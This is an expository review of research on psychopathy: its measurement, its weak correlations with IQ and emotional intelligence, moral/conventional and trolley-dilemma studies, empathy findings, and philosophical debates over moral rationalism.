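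The usual cut-off score for psychopathy in North America is 30. European researchers often use 25, according to *Oxytocin normalizes the implicit processing of fearful faces in psychopathy*. Both cut-offs are conventions, because psychopathy is a matter of degree. *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance* notes that researchers working only from files also tend to use 25, because ratings made without an interview can be slightly low.

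The adviser might not reach either cut-off. She could score 16 points for charm, lying and callousness, but she plans patiently, and if she was also a well-behaved child, she would struggle to score the other 14 points needed to reach 30. A study of people who score above 30 would then exclude the kind of person whose intelligence is most in question.

Outside prisons, researchers mostly use questionnaires to measure psychopathy. The Levenson scale has 26 statements and gives separate scores for "primary" psychopathy, which is callous and manipulative, and "secondary" psychopathy, which is impulsive. The Psychopathic Personality Inventory also measures fearless dominance, which combines social boldness with calm under stress and which some psychologists think should not be part of a measure of psychopathy. All these questionnaires depend on truthful answers, but people with psychopathic traits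 may lie easily.

### Where the clever psychopath came from

In *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley listed good "intelligence" among 16 characteristics of psychopaths. Watts, Salekin and colleagues (2016), in *Psychopathy*, quote his claim that the psychopath is "often, if not usually, of superior intelligence when measured scientifically". They explain that he put the word in quotation marks because psychopaths so often behave foolishly. They also cite a study in which independent raters judged 14 of Cleckley's 15 published cases to be above average in intelligence.

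Those 15 people are a poor guide to psychopathy in general. Hare and the psychologist Craig Neumann have argued that Cleckley's patients were mostly educated people of average or high social standing. Cleckley may also have chosen the most striking ones to write about, and brilliance makes a liar more memorable. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* suggests that Cleckley mostly meant a pretence of learning rather than real ability, but this is hard to reconcile with the words "when measured scientifically".

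Hare drew on Cleckley's list when he designed his checklist but left intelligence out. If he had kept it, clever people would have scored higher for psychopathy by definition, and the correlation with IQ would have meant little.

Film characters such as Hannibal Lecter have reinforced the image of the intelligent psychopath. Silverio, Lyons and Burton (2023), in *Dangerously Intelligent*, cite a study in which jurors who saw a murderer as psychopathic also saw him as intelligent. In their own experiment, 458 people read 12 character sketches and rated from 0 to 10 how likely each character was to have a high IQ and to have gone to university. Callous characters averaged 5.5, compared with 6.2 for those low in callousness, and impulsive characters averaged 3.1, compared with 6.7 for those low in impulsivity. People may associate intelligence with the word "psychopath" but not with the behaviour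 it describes.

### The average correlation

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) tested two opposite hypotheses. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that highly intelligent people are more likely to exploit others. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that less intelligent people turn to manipulation because they cannot succeed in more respectable ways.

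O'Boyle and colleagues combined 48 samples, totaling 10,313 people. Participants had taken an intelligence test and a measure of at least one "dark triad" trait, meaning psychopathy, narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance) or Machiavellianism (cynical, calculating manipulation). The average correlations between intelligence and these traits ranged from −.05 to .03, which supports neither hypothesis. But they excluded prisoners and psychiatric patients, so few participants are likely to have been severely psychopathic.

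Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, included both groups. The average of 105 correlations between psychopathy and intelligence was −.07. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, which covers 143 studies, found an average of −.075 for psychopathy, based on 34,253 people. It found no reliable link between intelligence and narcissism or Machiavellianism. The two reviews draw partly on the same studies, so their results for psychopathy are not fully independent.

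A correlation of −.07 is very weak. One standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, so the best guess for someone one standard deviation above average in psychopathy is an IQ lower than average by

.07 × 15 = 1.05 points

The share of variance is .07², or about half of one per cent.

A link this weak does little to rule out people like the adviser. About one person in 260 has an IQ of 140 or more. If both traits follow a bell curve and the correlation is the same at the extremes, about one in 410 people who are two standard deviations above average in psychopathy would have an IQ that high. Clever psychopaths would be rare mainly because very high IQs and severe psychopathy are each rare.

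The link may be a little stronger for verbal ability. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found average correlations of −.12 with verbal scores and −.05 with non-verbal scores. Schooling could explain the difference, since children who play truant or get suspended miss lessons that would have improved their vocabulary. But *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* reports no meaningful difference between verbal and non-verbal scores.

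Defining intelligence more widely makes little difference to its correlation with psychopathy. Watts and colleagues gave 1,257 American students a psychopathy questionnaire and several ability tests. Total psychopathy scores correlated at −.04 with vocabulary and −.06 with abstract reasoning. The correlations with Sternberg's analytic, creative and practical abilities were .01, −.08 and −.04.

### Charm, callousness and conduct

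A total score can hide opposite tendencies, so researchers have also examined the four facets. Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits*, did this with a long-running study of boys from a working-class part of London. The boys took a matrix test and a vocabulary test at the age of 8. Forty years later, researchers scored 292 of the original 411 on a 12-item version of Hare's checklist. The correlations with overall intelligence can be set beside the averages from the 2019 review:

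| | 2019 review | London men |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | .14 | −.07 |
| Affective | −.16 | −.19 |
| Lifestyle | −.05 | −.19 |
| Antisocial | −.12 | −.26 |
| Total score | −.07 | −.24 |

The review's figures for the lifestyle and antisocial facets are not reliably different from zero, and neither is the London figure for the interpersonal facet.

The positive correlation for the interpersonal facet would mean that charming, manipulative people are slightly more intelligent than average. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues suggest that this is what Cleckley noticed. But the evidence is thin, because the result only just reached statistical significance and came from a small number of studies. The same review found no reliable link between this facet and either verbal or non-verbal scores, the two parts of a traditional full-scale IQ. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* also found the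 facet unrelated to intelligence.

Fearless dominance and similar measures of boldness also correlated positively with intelligence, at .15. But boldness is not the same as a lack of concern for others, and a good firefighter needs to be very bold.

The affective facet matters most here because it comes closest to measuring a lack of moral concern. It correlated negatively with intelligence in both datasets, so more intelligent people seem to be slightly less callous. Even the stronger correlation, −.19, accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variance.

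Much of this link between intelligence and callousness may reflect antisocial behaviour. Among the London men, callousness and antisocial behaviour correlated at .57. If intelligence were linked to callousness only through antisocial behaviour, the expected correlation would be −.26 × .57 = −.15, which is most of the −.19 that Kavish and colleagues found. Raters also infer callousness partly from what people have done, so a long record of assaults may raise a man's callousness score. *Psychopathy Scores Predict Recidivism in High-risk Youth*, a study of 254 young people with an average IQ of 92, also found a correlation of −.19 between intelligence and the combined lifestyle and antisocial score.

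The men in the London study took the intelligence tests long before they could have gone to prison, so adult life cannot have lowered their scores. Adjusting for their fathers' occupations barely changed the results. But nobody measured the boys' callousness at 8, and it could already have affected how they did at school. The study also covers mainly mild traits. The average psychopathy score at 48 was 3.5 out of 24, and no one reached 18, the equivalent of 30 on the full checklist.

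Antisocial personality disorder, which psychiatrists diagnose mainly from behaviour, offers another way to compare conduct with character. To be diagnosed, a person must have had serious conduct problems before 15 and, as an adult, persistently violate other people's rights. The criteria do not include superficial charm or a lack of empathy, and only a minority of people with the diagnosis reach the usual cut-off for psychopathy.

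In the 2019 review, the disorder had an average correlation of −.13 with intelligence across 14 results, compared with −.07 for psychopathy. These correlations amount to a drop of about two IQ points per standard deviation for the disorder and one for psychopathy. A stronger correlation for the disorder would make sense if low intelligence goes with antisocial conduct more than with a callous character, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

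### Solving problems about emotions

Psychopathy has a stronger link with emotional intelligence than with IQ, at least when researchers measure emotional intelligence as an ability. *The relationship between trait psychopathy and emotional intelligence*, by Megías, Gómez-Leal and colleagues, combines 13 studies, covering 2,401 people who took the MSCEIT, a test of how well people identify, understand and manage emotions. The average correlation was −.21, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variance, a small share but about nine times the share for IQ.

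The result depends on how researchers measure psychopathy. Leaving out the four studies that used Hare's checklist strengthened the correlation to −.28. Hare's checklist and the questionnaires define psychopathy somewhat differently, and most of the 13 studies tested people without a clinical condition. The finding may therefore apply better to students with callous attitudes than to violent offenders.

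As with noticing harm, a low score could reflect low interest rather than low ability, and paying people for correct answers would help separate the two.

Questionnaires about emotional intelligence are even harder to interpret. In the study by Watts and colleagues, students high in fearless dominance tended to rate their emotional skills highly, while impulsive, self-centred students tended to rate theirs low. Most of these links shrank sharply once the researchers accounted for ordinary personality traits such as extraversion, so the ratings seem to reflect temperament at least as much as ability.

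### Why studies disagree

The correlations behind the average of −.07 vary from study to study. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues estimate that 83 per cent of this variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. They tested whether age, sex, country, type of sample or choice of test could explain it. Only sex made a reliable difference to the overall correlation, which was −.19 in samples of women and −.03 in samples of men. They warn against reading much into this difference until others replicate it, and Watts and colleagues found almost the same pattern in male students as in their whole sample. The regression analyses in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* also left most of the variation unexplained.

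Many studies took place in prisons, which may have weakened the correlations they found. Prisoners tend to score high on the checklist and below average on IQ tests, and a narrow range of scores weakens correlations. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, for example, pooled the raw data from seven studies. Most of the separate correlations were around −.1, but the correlation across all 966 people was −.32, accounting for about 10 per cent of the variance.

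A restricted range in each sample could explain the jump, but so could differences between the samples. Suppose researchers test equal numbers of people in an open clinic and a high-security prison, and psychopathy is unrelated to IQ in both places:

| | Average psychopathy score | Average IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 15 | 100 |
| Prison | 29 | 88 |

If the standard deviations within each place are 6 for psychopathy and 12 for IQ, the pooled correlation will be −.34, even though IQ does not predict psychopathy among people in the same place. Watts and colleagues corrected their students' results for restricted range and found no meaningful change, which is some reason to doubt that a strong link went undetected in the separate samples.

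If clever psychopaths are better at avoiding conviction, those in prison will be less intelligent than psychopaths in general. Findings conflict on whether intelligence makes psychopathic people less likely to offend. Some studies found that the brighter ones offended less, some that they offended more, and some found no difference. Study design can also hide a link between psychopathy and intelligence, because researchers who compare psychopathic prisoners with other prisoners often choose groups with similar IQs so that intelligence cannot explain their results.

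Studies outside prison avoid some of these problems but usually rely on participants' descriptions of themselves. O'Boyle and colleagues recommend using ratings from people who know the participants instead. Those ratings might still fail to identify someone like the adviser until her clients found out where their money had gone.

### What an ordinary IQ leaves open

The correlations are good evidence that intelligence and psychopathy vary almost independently, so knowing someone's IQ barely helps in guessing how callous they are. People with psychopathy may still reason abnormally about some things, because a person can have an average IQ despite a serious weakness in an ability that the test barely measures.

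*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* cites research suggesting that people with psychopathy process information abnormally in very specific ways that are unrelated to general intelligence. Psychologists therefore test particular abilities separately. *Executive functions in psychopathy* (2024) pools 50 studies, with 5,694 people in total, to find out which control processes, such as planning ahead or holding back a response, are impaired. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reviews tests of how well people work out what others think and feel.

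Stanovich's distinction between having an ability and using it also applies to psychopathy. A man who can solve a puzzle when asked may never stop to consider what will happen to him if he punches someone. Standard intelligence tests also do not measure whether he can tell a moral rule from a convention, such as a dress code, so researchers have had to study that separately.

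## Whether psychopaths can tell right from wrong

A man with psychopathy may know that assault and illegal parking are both forbidden but see no deeper difference between them. Psychologists test for this with the moral/conventional task, which Elliot Turiel developed for children. The experimenter describes someone breaking a rule and asks whether the act would still be wrong if an authority figure allowed it.

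Wonderly's *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* gives hitting and hair-pulling as typical moral breaches, and drinking soup from the bowl and wearing pyjamas to school as conventional ones. Children as young as three can tell some of these apart. They agree that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but say that hitting would be wrong whatever the teacher said. In the full task, people also judge how serious each breach is and explain why it is wrong. They are expected to rate moral breaches as more serious and to give harm to the victim as the reason they are wrong.

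### Blair's inmates

In 1995 the British psychologist James Blair gave the task to ten psychopathic and ten non-psychopathic inmates of secure hospitals. Unlike the non-psychopathic inmates, the psychopathic ones did not draw the distinction, and they were less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong.

Blair's psychopathic inmates tended to treat breaches of convention as if they were moral ones, saying that even talking in class would still be wrong if the teacher permitted it. This mistake was unexpected, because someone who sees every rule as a mere convention should say that hitting is all right once the teacher permits it.

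Blair suggested that the inmates were trying to look good. An inmate who hopes for early release may want to show that he now respects every rule. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, mentions that the same answers could instead mean that people with psychopathy regard all norms as moral.

The hope of release cannot be the whole explanation, because the other inmates presumably wanted to get out too. Blair could answer that the psychopathic inmates saw no difference between the two kinds of rule, so when they tried to sound strict, they were strict about everything. But an inmate who did see the difference might also decide that the strictest answer was the safest, and the task cannot distinguish him from one who did not.

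Cima and colleagues also point out that the stories were written for children, so nobody knows how the inmates would have judged stories written for adults. They add that young people with psychopathic tendencies made the opposite mistake, judging most of the acts permissible. It is unclear why a lack of empathy would make boys too lenient and men too strict.

A later study of 115 male adolescent offenders in north-west England only partly supported Blair. According to Levy, offenders high in psychopathy could tell which breaches were moral, but did not reliably judge that moral breaches would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed them.

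### Removing the reason to look good

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task so that prisoners could not make a good impression by condemning everything. They gave 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy a list of acts, told them that exactly half were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to decide which half.

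Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners sorted the acts. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to infer that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong. Their caution is warranted because a correlation in a sample of 109 has to reach about .19 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a weak link.

Telling people how many acts were moral breaches also made the task easier. If they are told that five of ten acts are moral breaches, someone who recognises those five can put the rest in the conventional group without thinking about them.

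Levy's more basic objection is that inmates in the new version had to judge whether normal people would think an act wrong without the rule, whereas Blair asked his whether they themselves thought so. An anthropologist can learn which acts a community condemns, and predict its verdict on a new one, without sharing its beliefs. An inmate could sort the list correctly in the same way, and the adviser certainly could, since she makes her living by predicting what respectable people will think.

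Intelligence seems to have helped the prisoners a good deal. Aharoni and colleagues report that IQ helped explain performance, and Levy puts its share of the variance at 54 per cent. If that figure refers to IQ alone, the correlation was about .73, which is higher than the correlation between IQ-type tests and Stanovich's full rationality test. A correlation that strong should be replicated before anyone relies on it. It would make sense if prisoners were partly working out a pattern in how other people use the word "wrong", because intelligence tests largely measure the ability to spot patterns.

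Some facets of psychopathy predicted performance, though the total score did not. Levy reports that prisoners with higher scores on the affective facet, which covers callousness and lack of remorse, made more mistakes. He suggests that people fall back on their own reactions when they cannot work out an answer, and that these prisoners' reactions were a poor guide. This finding fits Blair's idea that a lack of feeling for victims impairs moral judgement, but it comes from one of several facets in one study.

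### Dilemmas and accidents

Other researchers have used sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a person can flip a switch to divert it towards a single victim. In the other, the person can stop it only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people find the push harder to accept, although the numbers are the same. If an emotional reaction to hurting someone directly explains this, people with psychopathy should be more willing to push.

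Cima and colleagues used seven dilemmas of the first kind and 14 of the second. Their psychopathic offenders answered much as other people did. All three groups approved less often of harming someone at close quarters, and the psychopathic offenders were not significantly more willing to do it for other people's benefit.

With only 14 psychopathic offenders, the study could have missed a sizeable difference. In four of the 11 dilemmas about harming someone at close quarters to benefit others, their approval rate was 20 to 40 percentage points higher than the other groups'. If half of all people would approve of the harm, a gap of at least 20 points between groups of 14 and 23 would occur by chance about one time in four. The researchers were right not to treat these gaps as established, but the gaps are not evidence that the groups think alike.

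They also tried to check whether the offenders were lying about the dilemmas by asking direct questions, such as how important it is to keep a promise to a friend. Scores were again similar. But a practised liar knows the expected answer to that question, so this check would not catch him.

The claim that psychopaths "don't care" has less support than the claim that they know right from wrong. The first claim rests on the offenders' crimes and on earlier research into psychopaths' emotions. Cima and colleagues did measure cortisol, a stress hormone, before and after a stressful task. It rose in the other two groups but not reliably in the psychopathic offenders. This suggests that they were calm under pressure, not that they were indifferent to other people.

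Larger studies have often found that people with more psychopathic traits respond differently to moral dilemmas. Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro reported in 2011 that students with more of these traits were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, and Pinto and Barbosa (2023), in *Psychopathy, Emotional Recognition, and Moral Judgment in Female Inmates*, linked psychopathy to the same choice. Michael Koenigs and colleagues found the same tendency among male prisoners, but mainly in dilemmas without direct physical harm. In dilemmas with direct harm, the difference was clearest in psychopathic prisoners with low anxiety.

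In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) link psychopathic traits to what people say they would do, but not to what they say is acceptable.

Someone who thinks pushing is acceptable isn't necessarily morally ignorant. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone, and many would say that pushing the man is right. Someone might give that same answer out of concern for the five people on the track or because killing a stranger doesn't bother him.

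Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) avoided that problem by using stories that varied both what a person intended and what happened. They tested 20 psychopathic offenders and 25 other offenders. The two groups gave similar verdicts on deliberate harm, failed attempts and harmless acts. The psychopathic offenders were more lenient only about accidents, as when a woman puts white powder in a friend's coffee, believing it is sugar, but it is poison and the friend dies.

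Their leniency is not obviously a mistake, since the woman meant no harm. Most people still hesitate to call what she did permissible, perhaps because the friend's death troubles them. If it troubles people with psychopathy less, they may find it easier to judge her by her intention alone. In that case, the participants with psychopathy knew the relevant rule but reacted less strongly to what happened to the victim.

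Cardinale and Marsh (2015) found a similar pattern with fear. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, psychopathy was only weakly related to judgements about physically harming people, but more strongly related to judgements about frightening them. Anyone can see a broken arm, but seeing what is wrong with terrifying someone requires some idea of what terror is like. Wonderly quotes a rapist with a high psychopathy score who acknowledged that his victims were frightened but said he didn't really understand it, because he had been scared himself and had not found it unpleasant.

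### The pooled results

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies of 4,376 people who had answered sacrificial dilemmas or taken tests based on Kohlberg's stages. They did not include studies of the moral/conventional task. A positive correlation meant that people with more psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice someone in the dilemmas or reasoned at a lower level on the tests.

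| | Average correlation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| All tests | .14 | 2.0% |
| Sacrificial dilemmas | .16 | 2.6% |
| Kohlberg-style tests | .10 | 1.0% |

The article's summary describes the two lower correlations as statistically significant, but the detailed results give a probability of .11 for the Kohlberg-style tests, above the usual threshold of .05. The average correlation was .18 in published studies and .03 in unpublished ones. The difference was not quite significant, but it suggests that the published record may exaggerate the link.

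Of the Kohlberg-style measures, the P score on the Defining Issues Test was the most strongly linked to psychopathic traits. In five samples, people with more of these traits had lower P scores, meaning that they gave less weight to principled considerations when ranking reasons. The average correlation was −.22. That correlation accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variance, and the newer N2 index showed no reliable link in the two samples that used it.

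Results vary widely around these averages, and Marshall and colleagues estimate that 85 per cent of the variation reflects real differences rather than chance. Neither the type of participant nor the facet of psychopathy explained much of it, though there were too few studies to detect a moderate effect. One unpublished study of 29 violent offenders even found that the more callous men appealed to advanced moral reasons more often.

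Severe psychopathy is also rare in these data. In the paper's list of samples, only about 370 of the 4,376 people belonged to groups classed as forensic. Most of the others were students or members of the public who had filled in questionnaires. The pooled figures are therefore good evidence that callous people in general judge hypothetical cases much as others do, but weaker evidence about the men Blair and Cima studied.

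### Larsen's criticism and a reply

In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen says he thinks the evidence is bad enough to discredit the popular picture of the psychopath. He rejects the idea that psychopaths are "morally colorblind" and wants psychopathy assessments kept out of court. Courts widely use these assessments to inform decisions about sentencing and rehabilitation (Larsen, McLaren and colleagues, *Do psychopathic persons lack empathy?*, 2025).

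In an earlier article, Larsen cites the meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues as showing that researchers cannot rule out that psychopathic people are as capable of moral judgement as anyone else. That is a fair reading of their conclusion, but the studies are small and disagree with one another, so they do not show that the two groups are equally capable. They do undermine any claim made to a jury that science has shown a defendant to be incapable of moral judgement.

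Larsen and two colleagues went further in a 2020 review, which found "no consistent, well-replicated evidence" of deficits in moral judgement. Researchers quoted by Ethical Psychology reply that the review considered only the traditional kind of dilemma. A person who agrees to push the man off the bridge may want to save lives, may not mind breaking the rule against killing, or may simply be quicker to act. The traditional method does not distinguish between these three explanations.

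These researchers use the CNI model, named after consequences, norms and inaction. Each dilemma has several versions, which vary in whether acting does more good than harm and whether a moral norm forbids or requires the act. Someone is sensitive to consequences if their answers change with the balance of good and harm, and sensitive to norms if their answers change with the norm. Someone who refuses to act in every version has a preference for inaction.

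In a study of 443 people that used this method, those with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to moral norms, so the older dilemmas may have hidden a real difference. But people might be less sensitive to a norm because they don't know it or because they give it less weight. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research with the model, describes an experiment that tried to separate these possibilities. Some American participants said whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others said whether society would. If people with psychopathic traits differ only in what they think society approves of, the traits should predict both sets of answers equally well. The results suggested that they differ both in how they understand society's standards and in their personal standards.

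### Knowing, understanding and feeling

Suppose the adviser's firm forbids taking clients' money and also forbids wearing jeans. An employee could know that taking the money would still be wrong if her manager allowed it, but wearing jeans would not. She could also understand that the rule about money protects people from losing the savings they live on. That would let her recognise a wrong that no rule mentions, such as designing a form so confusing that elderly clients give up trying to withdraw their money. And she could care about the harm to clients, so that it gave her a reason not to take their money.

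Researchers have most thoroughly tested whether psychopaths know which acts other people condemn. In Aharoni's version of the task, people only have to sort acts, which they can do by remembering what others condemn. Most people with psychopathy seem to do reasonably well. Marshall and colleagues, who quote John Johns and Herbert Quay's old remark that psychopaths "know the words, but not the music", suggest that some may give the socially appropriate answer because they have learned the norm.

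The moral/conventional task is an imperfect measure of even this first kind of knowledge. Levy points out that its criteria for a moral rule do not always occur together. Boxers waive their right not to be punched, so consent can remove a moral objection. A pinch hurts someone but is less serious than blocking a motorway entrance at rush hour. Some religious believers think an act is wrong because God forbids it, which makes authority the basis of morality. Such a believer might fail the task without being morally ignorant.

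Researchers have tested understanding less. Blair asked inmates to explain why acts were wrong, and found that the psychopathic ones spoke less about victims. Results from the Defining Issues Test, which asks people to rank reasons, also hint at a weakness. But a person may leave out the victim either because he doesn't understand that the victim matters or because the victim doesn't come to mind. The ranking test also supplies the reasons, so people don't have to work out for themselves what is wrong with something like the confusing form.

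Philosophers disagree about how much a person must understand before "That was wrong" counts as a moral judgement. Adina Roskies, whom Wonderly discusses, thinks psychopaths have moral concepts, even if impaired ones. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine think psychopaths' odd use of moral language shows that they are not making genuine moral judgements. One man, after describing how he had kidnapped, repeatedly raped and killed a woman, advised his interviewer to practise caring, communication and compassion in relationships. A single remark cannot show whether a man fails to understand compassion or merely likes to sound wise, although it is hard to believe that this man understood his own advice. Researchers also tend to publish the most startling remarks.

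Levy predicts that people with psychopathy, asked in the right way and with no reason to impress anyone, would deny that some moral rules bind them. Questionnaires about moral foundations come closest to testing this. In a second analysis, of 4,294 people, Marshall and colleagues found that those with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm, with an average correlation of −.26, stronger than any of the main averages for dilemmas or moral reasoning. They also gave less weight to fairness (−.17), purity (−.15) and authority (−.14), and the correlation for harm was not reliably larger than these. The result suggests that people with more psychopathic traits differ from others more in what they say matters to them than in what they judge to be wrong. People may say that harm matters without feeling that it does, so researchers have also tried to measure empathy.

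### What empathy tests measure

Blair (2005) argues that "empathy" covers three separate abilities. Cognitive empathy is working out what other people think, motor empathy is mirroring their movements and expressions, and emotional empathy is responding to their feelings. In his view, psychopathy impairs one form of emotional empathy but not cognitive or motor empathy.

The philosopher Heidi Maibom doubts that the usual measures capture the part of emotional empathy that matters for morality. Lack of empathy is only one of the 20 items on Hare's checklist, so a person who has empathy can still score well above 30. Maibom knows of four questionnaire studies in which people with psychopathy reported ordinary concern for others, and only one that found a deficit. Researchers tend to dismiss these answers as lies, which is reasonable because people with psychopathy often lie. But some respondents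 may sincerely misjudge themselves because they don't know what other people feel when they are concerned for someone.

Bodily reactions are harder to fake. When people with psychopathy see someone in distress, they usually sweat less than others, and a sudden noise startles them less. Maibom objects that these measures record stress or fear. A nurse with a steady pulse stays to help a bleeding stranger, while a panicking passenger may run away. A weak stress reaction therefore does not show that a person lacks sympathy, meaning a warm concern for somebody else's good. It may still affect conduct if distress at other people's pain helps stop most of us from causing it.

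Brain scans suggest that people with psychopathy may have an ability to empathize that they don't always use. Several studies have found that they show less activity than other people in brain areas associated with empathy when they see someone in pain. When Harma Meffert and colleagues showed them a hand being slapped and asked them to try to feel what the person being slapped felt, the activity looked normal. Jean Decety and colleagues found that activity was also normal or close to normal when participants with psychopathy imagined a painful accident happening to themselves, but abnormally low when they imagined it happening to someone else.

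Activity in these areas is only indirect evidence of empathy, since other mental tasks also activate them. But recordings of the brain's electrical activity fit the same account. In a study by Decety and others, people with psychopathy had a normal first response to a picture of suffering, but their later response, which reflects continued attention, was much weaker. They seemed to notice the suffering and then lose interest in it.

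Maibom compares a psychopathic man's indifference to his victims with the way many people who love their dogs eat meat from factory farms and avoid thinking about how the animals lived. These people could feel for a pig if they tried, but they find it more convenient not to. On this view, the psychopathic man's indifference is a more extreme and more general version of this common habit.

Paying ordinary people can make them more accurate at reading what others feel, and it might do the same for people with psychopathy. That would not show whether they would still attend to a victim's feelings once the payments stopped.

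## What psychopathy and brain injury imply

Philosophers often use psychopathy as evidence that someone can be clever, and know right from wrong, without caring about it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some people with psychopathy have normal or high intelligence.
2. These people can reason about right and wrong.
3. They lack moral concern.
4. Therefore neither intelligence nor moral reasoning guarantees moral concern.

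The conclusion that good moral reasoning does not guarantee concern for other people is about what can happen, so it does not depend on averages. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 good moral reasoners care nothing for other people, compared with 100 in every 1,000 bad ones. Uncaring people would be five times as common among the bad reasoners, but the 20 would still be enough to establish the conclusion. A correlation near zero between reasoning and concern would not show that anyone lacks concern altogether, because everyone could have some concern even if the amount varied a good deal.

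The first premise is the safest. Rodriguez, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men*, assessed 811 men in prisons and a secure treatment centre. Scores on Hare's psychopathy checklist averaged 22.3, with a standard deviation of 7.1, so if they follow a bell curve, about 110 of the men reached the cut-off of 30. The 642 men with an IQ estimate averaged 99. Since psychopathy and IQ barely correlate, many of the 110 must have had an average IQ or better. But Müller and Cannon think general intelligence includes the ability to examine one's own goals, and if it does, an IQ test measures only part of it.

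The second premise is weaker, because most of the evidence shows only that people with psychopathy know which acts others condemn, not that they understand why.

Some psychopathic men respond almost normally to another person's pain when a researcher asks them to, so critics of the third premise can say that psychopathy reduces concern without removing it. But sympathy that appears only on request would rarely affect what anyone does. The argument also requires all three premises to be true of the same person, while most studies support different premises in different groups.

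### Is psychopathy a failure of reason?

Moral rationalists, most famously Kant, hold that the requirements of morality are requirements of reason, so someone who reasons well but does not care about morality is a problem for them. The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks psychopaths are such people. As Wonderly explains his argument, psychopaths seem to reason well but do badly on the moral/conventional task, which very young children and many people with severe cognitive disabilities can pass. Psychopaths lack a normal emotional reaction to suffering, so Nichols concludes that moral judgement depends on that reaction. According to Reichlin, Nichols also draws on evidence about autistic children.

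Nichols relies on results that later studies only partly replicated. If psychopaths can pass the task, he loses his evidence that they judge badly. Rationalists would be no better off, though, because they would have to explain how people can judge correctly yet ignore their judgement.

A rationalist can say that the theory describes what reason requires, so people who reason badly are no more evidence against it than people who add wrongly are against arithmetic. Two philosophers have defended rationalism by arguing that psychopaths do reason badly. Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, concludes that rationalism is compatible with the evidence. Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, argues that psychopaths have impaired practical reason, meaning they are bad at working out what to do.

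Kennett cites a case from Robert Hare in which a man on his way to a party wanted to buy beer but had forgotten his wallet. He didn't feel like walking back for it, so he picked up a heavy piece of wood and robbed the nearest petrol station, badly injuring the attendant and risking years in prison. Kennett adds that a psychopath may decide to become a professional athlete and, later the same day, a doctor, without the training for either or any plan to get it.

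Maibom points to impulsiveness, an inflated opinion of one's own abilities and a failure to change course when an action stops bringing rewards. She thinks people with these traits break Kant's rule of reason that whoever wants an end must also be willing to take the indispensable means within their power. She also thinks they would struggle to apply Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle, because it requires thinking through the consequences consistently.

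### Losing at cards

Jurjako and Malatesti (2016), in *Instrumental rationality in psychopathy*, describe the experiments behind Maibom's case. In one, by the psychologist Joseph Newman and colleagues, a player starts with ten chips and turns over as many of 100 cards as he likes. A picture card or an ace wins a chip, and a number card loses one. Losing cards make up 10 per cent of the first ten cards, 20 per cent of the next ten, and so on up to 100 per cent of the last ten. A player who stops after 40 or 50 cards can expect to gain 20 chips, while one who plays all 100 will lose the ten he started with. Psychopathic prisoners tended to keep playing for too long.

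In another game, players draw cards from four decks. Every ten cards from either of two decks pay $1,000 in play money but cost $1,250, while ten cards from either of the other two pay only $500 but cost $250. Psychopathic players chose more often from the higher-paying decks and lost more money. In a third experiment, people went through a maze by choosing one of four levers at each of 20 points, where one of the wrong levers gave an electric shock. Psychopathic participants were slower to learn to avoid the shocks.

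These people's scores may reflect unusual preferences, in which case they don't measure the ability to reason. This explanation suits the maze better than the card game. A man who keeps pressing the lever may not much mind the shock, since people with psychopathy seem to feel less fear than others. A man who keeps turning over cards may enjoy the gamble more than he values the chips, but this is less convincing because psychopathic prisoners played as well as anyone else when they could see their running total and had to pause before each choice. These changes are unlikely to have made them value the chips more.

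Jurjako and Malatesti prefer the explanation that psychopathic players fail to notice that the odds have changed. They compare such a player to a colour-blind person, who is not irrational for making mistakes in a game that depends on telling red from green. Recordings of brain activity give this explanation some support. When psychopathic offenders make an error, their brains react normally at first, but a later response that researchers link to conscious recognition of the error is weaker.

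Narrow attention can even be an advantage. In one test, people had to respond to a letter and ignore the letters on either side of it. When a cue showed where the letter would appear, the psychopathic participants were less distracted than the others.

Jurjako and Malatesti conclude that the experiments do not settle whether psychopaths are irrational, and they suggest asking players to say what they notice during the game. Their argument rebuts the claim that psychopaths refuse to take means they know about. But someone who regularly overlooks the bad consequences of his choices is still a poor practical reasoner in the ordinary sense, and Maibom could say that her argument needs only this. However, the weakness seems to depend on the situation. In a later article, Jurjako and Malatesti argue that test results do not show that psychopaths have a general incapacity for rational thought across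 settings.

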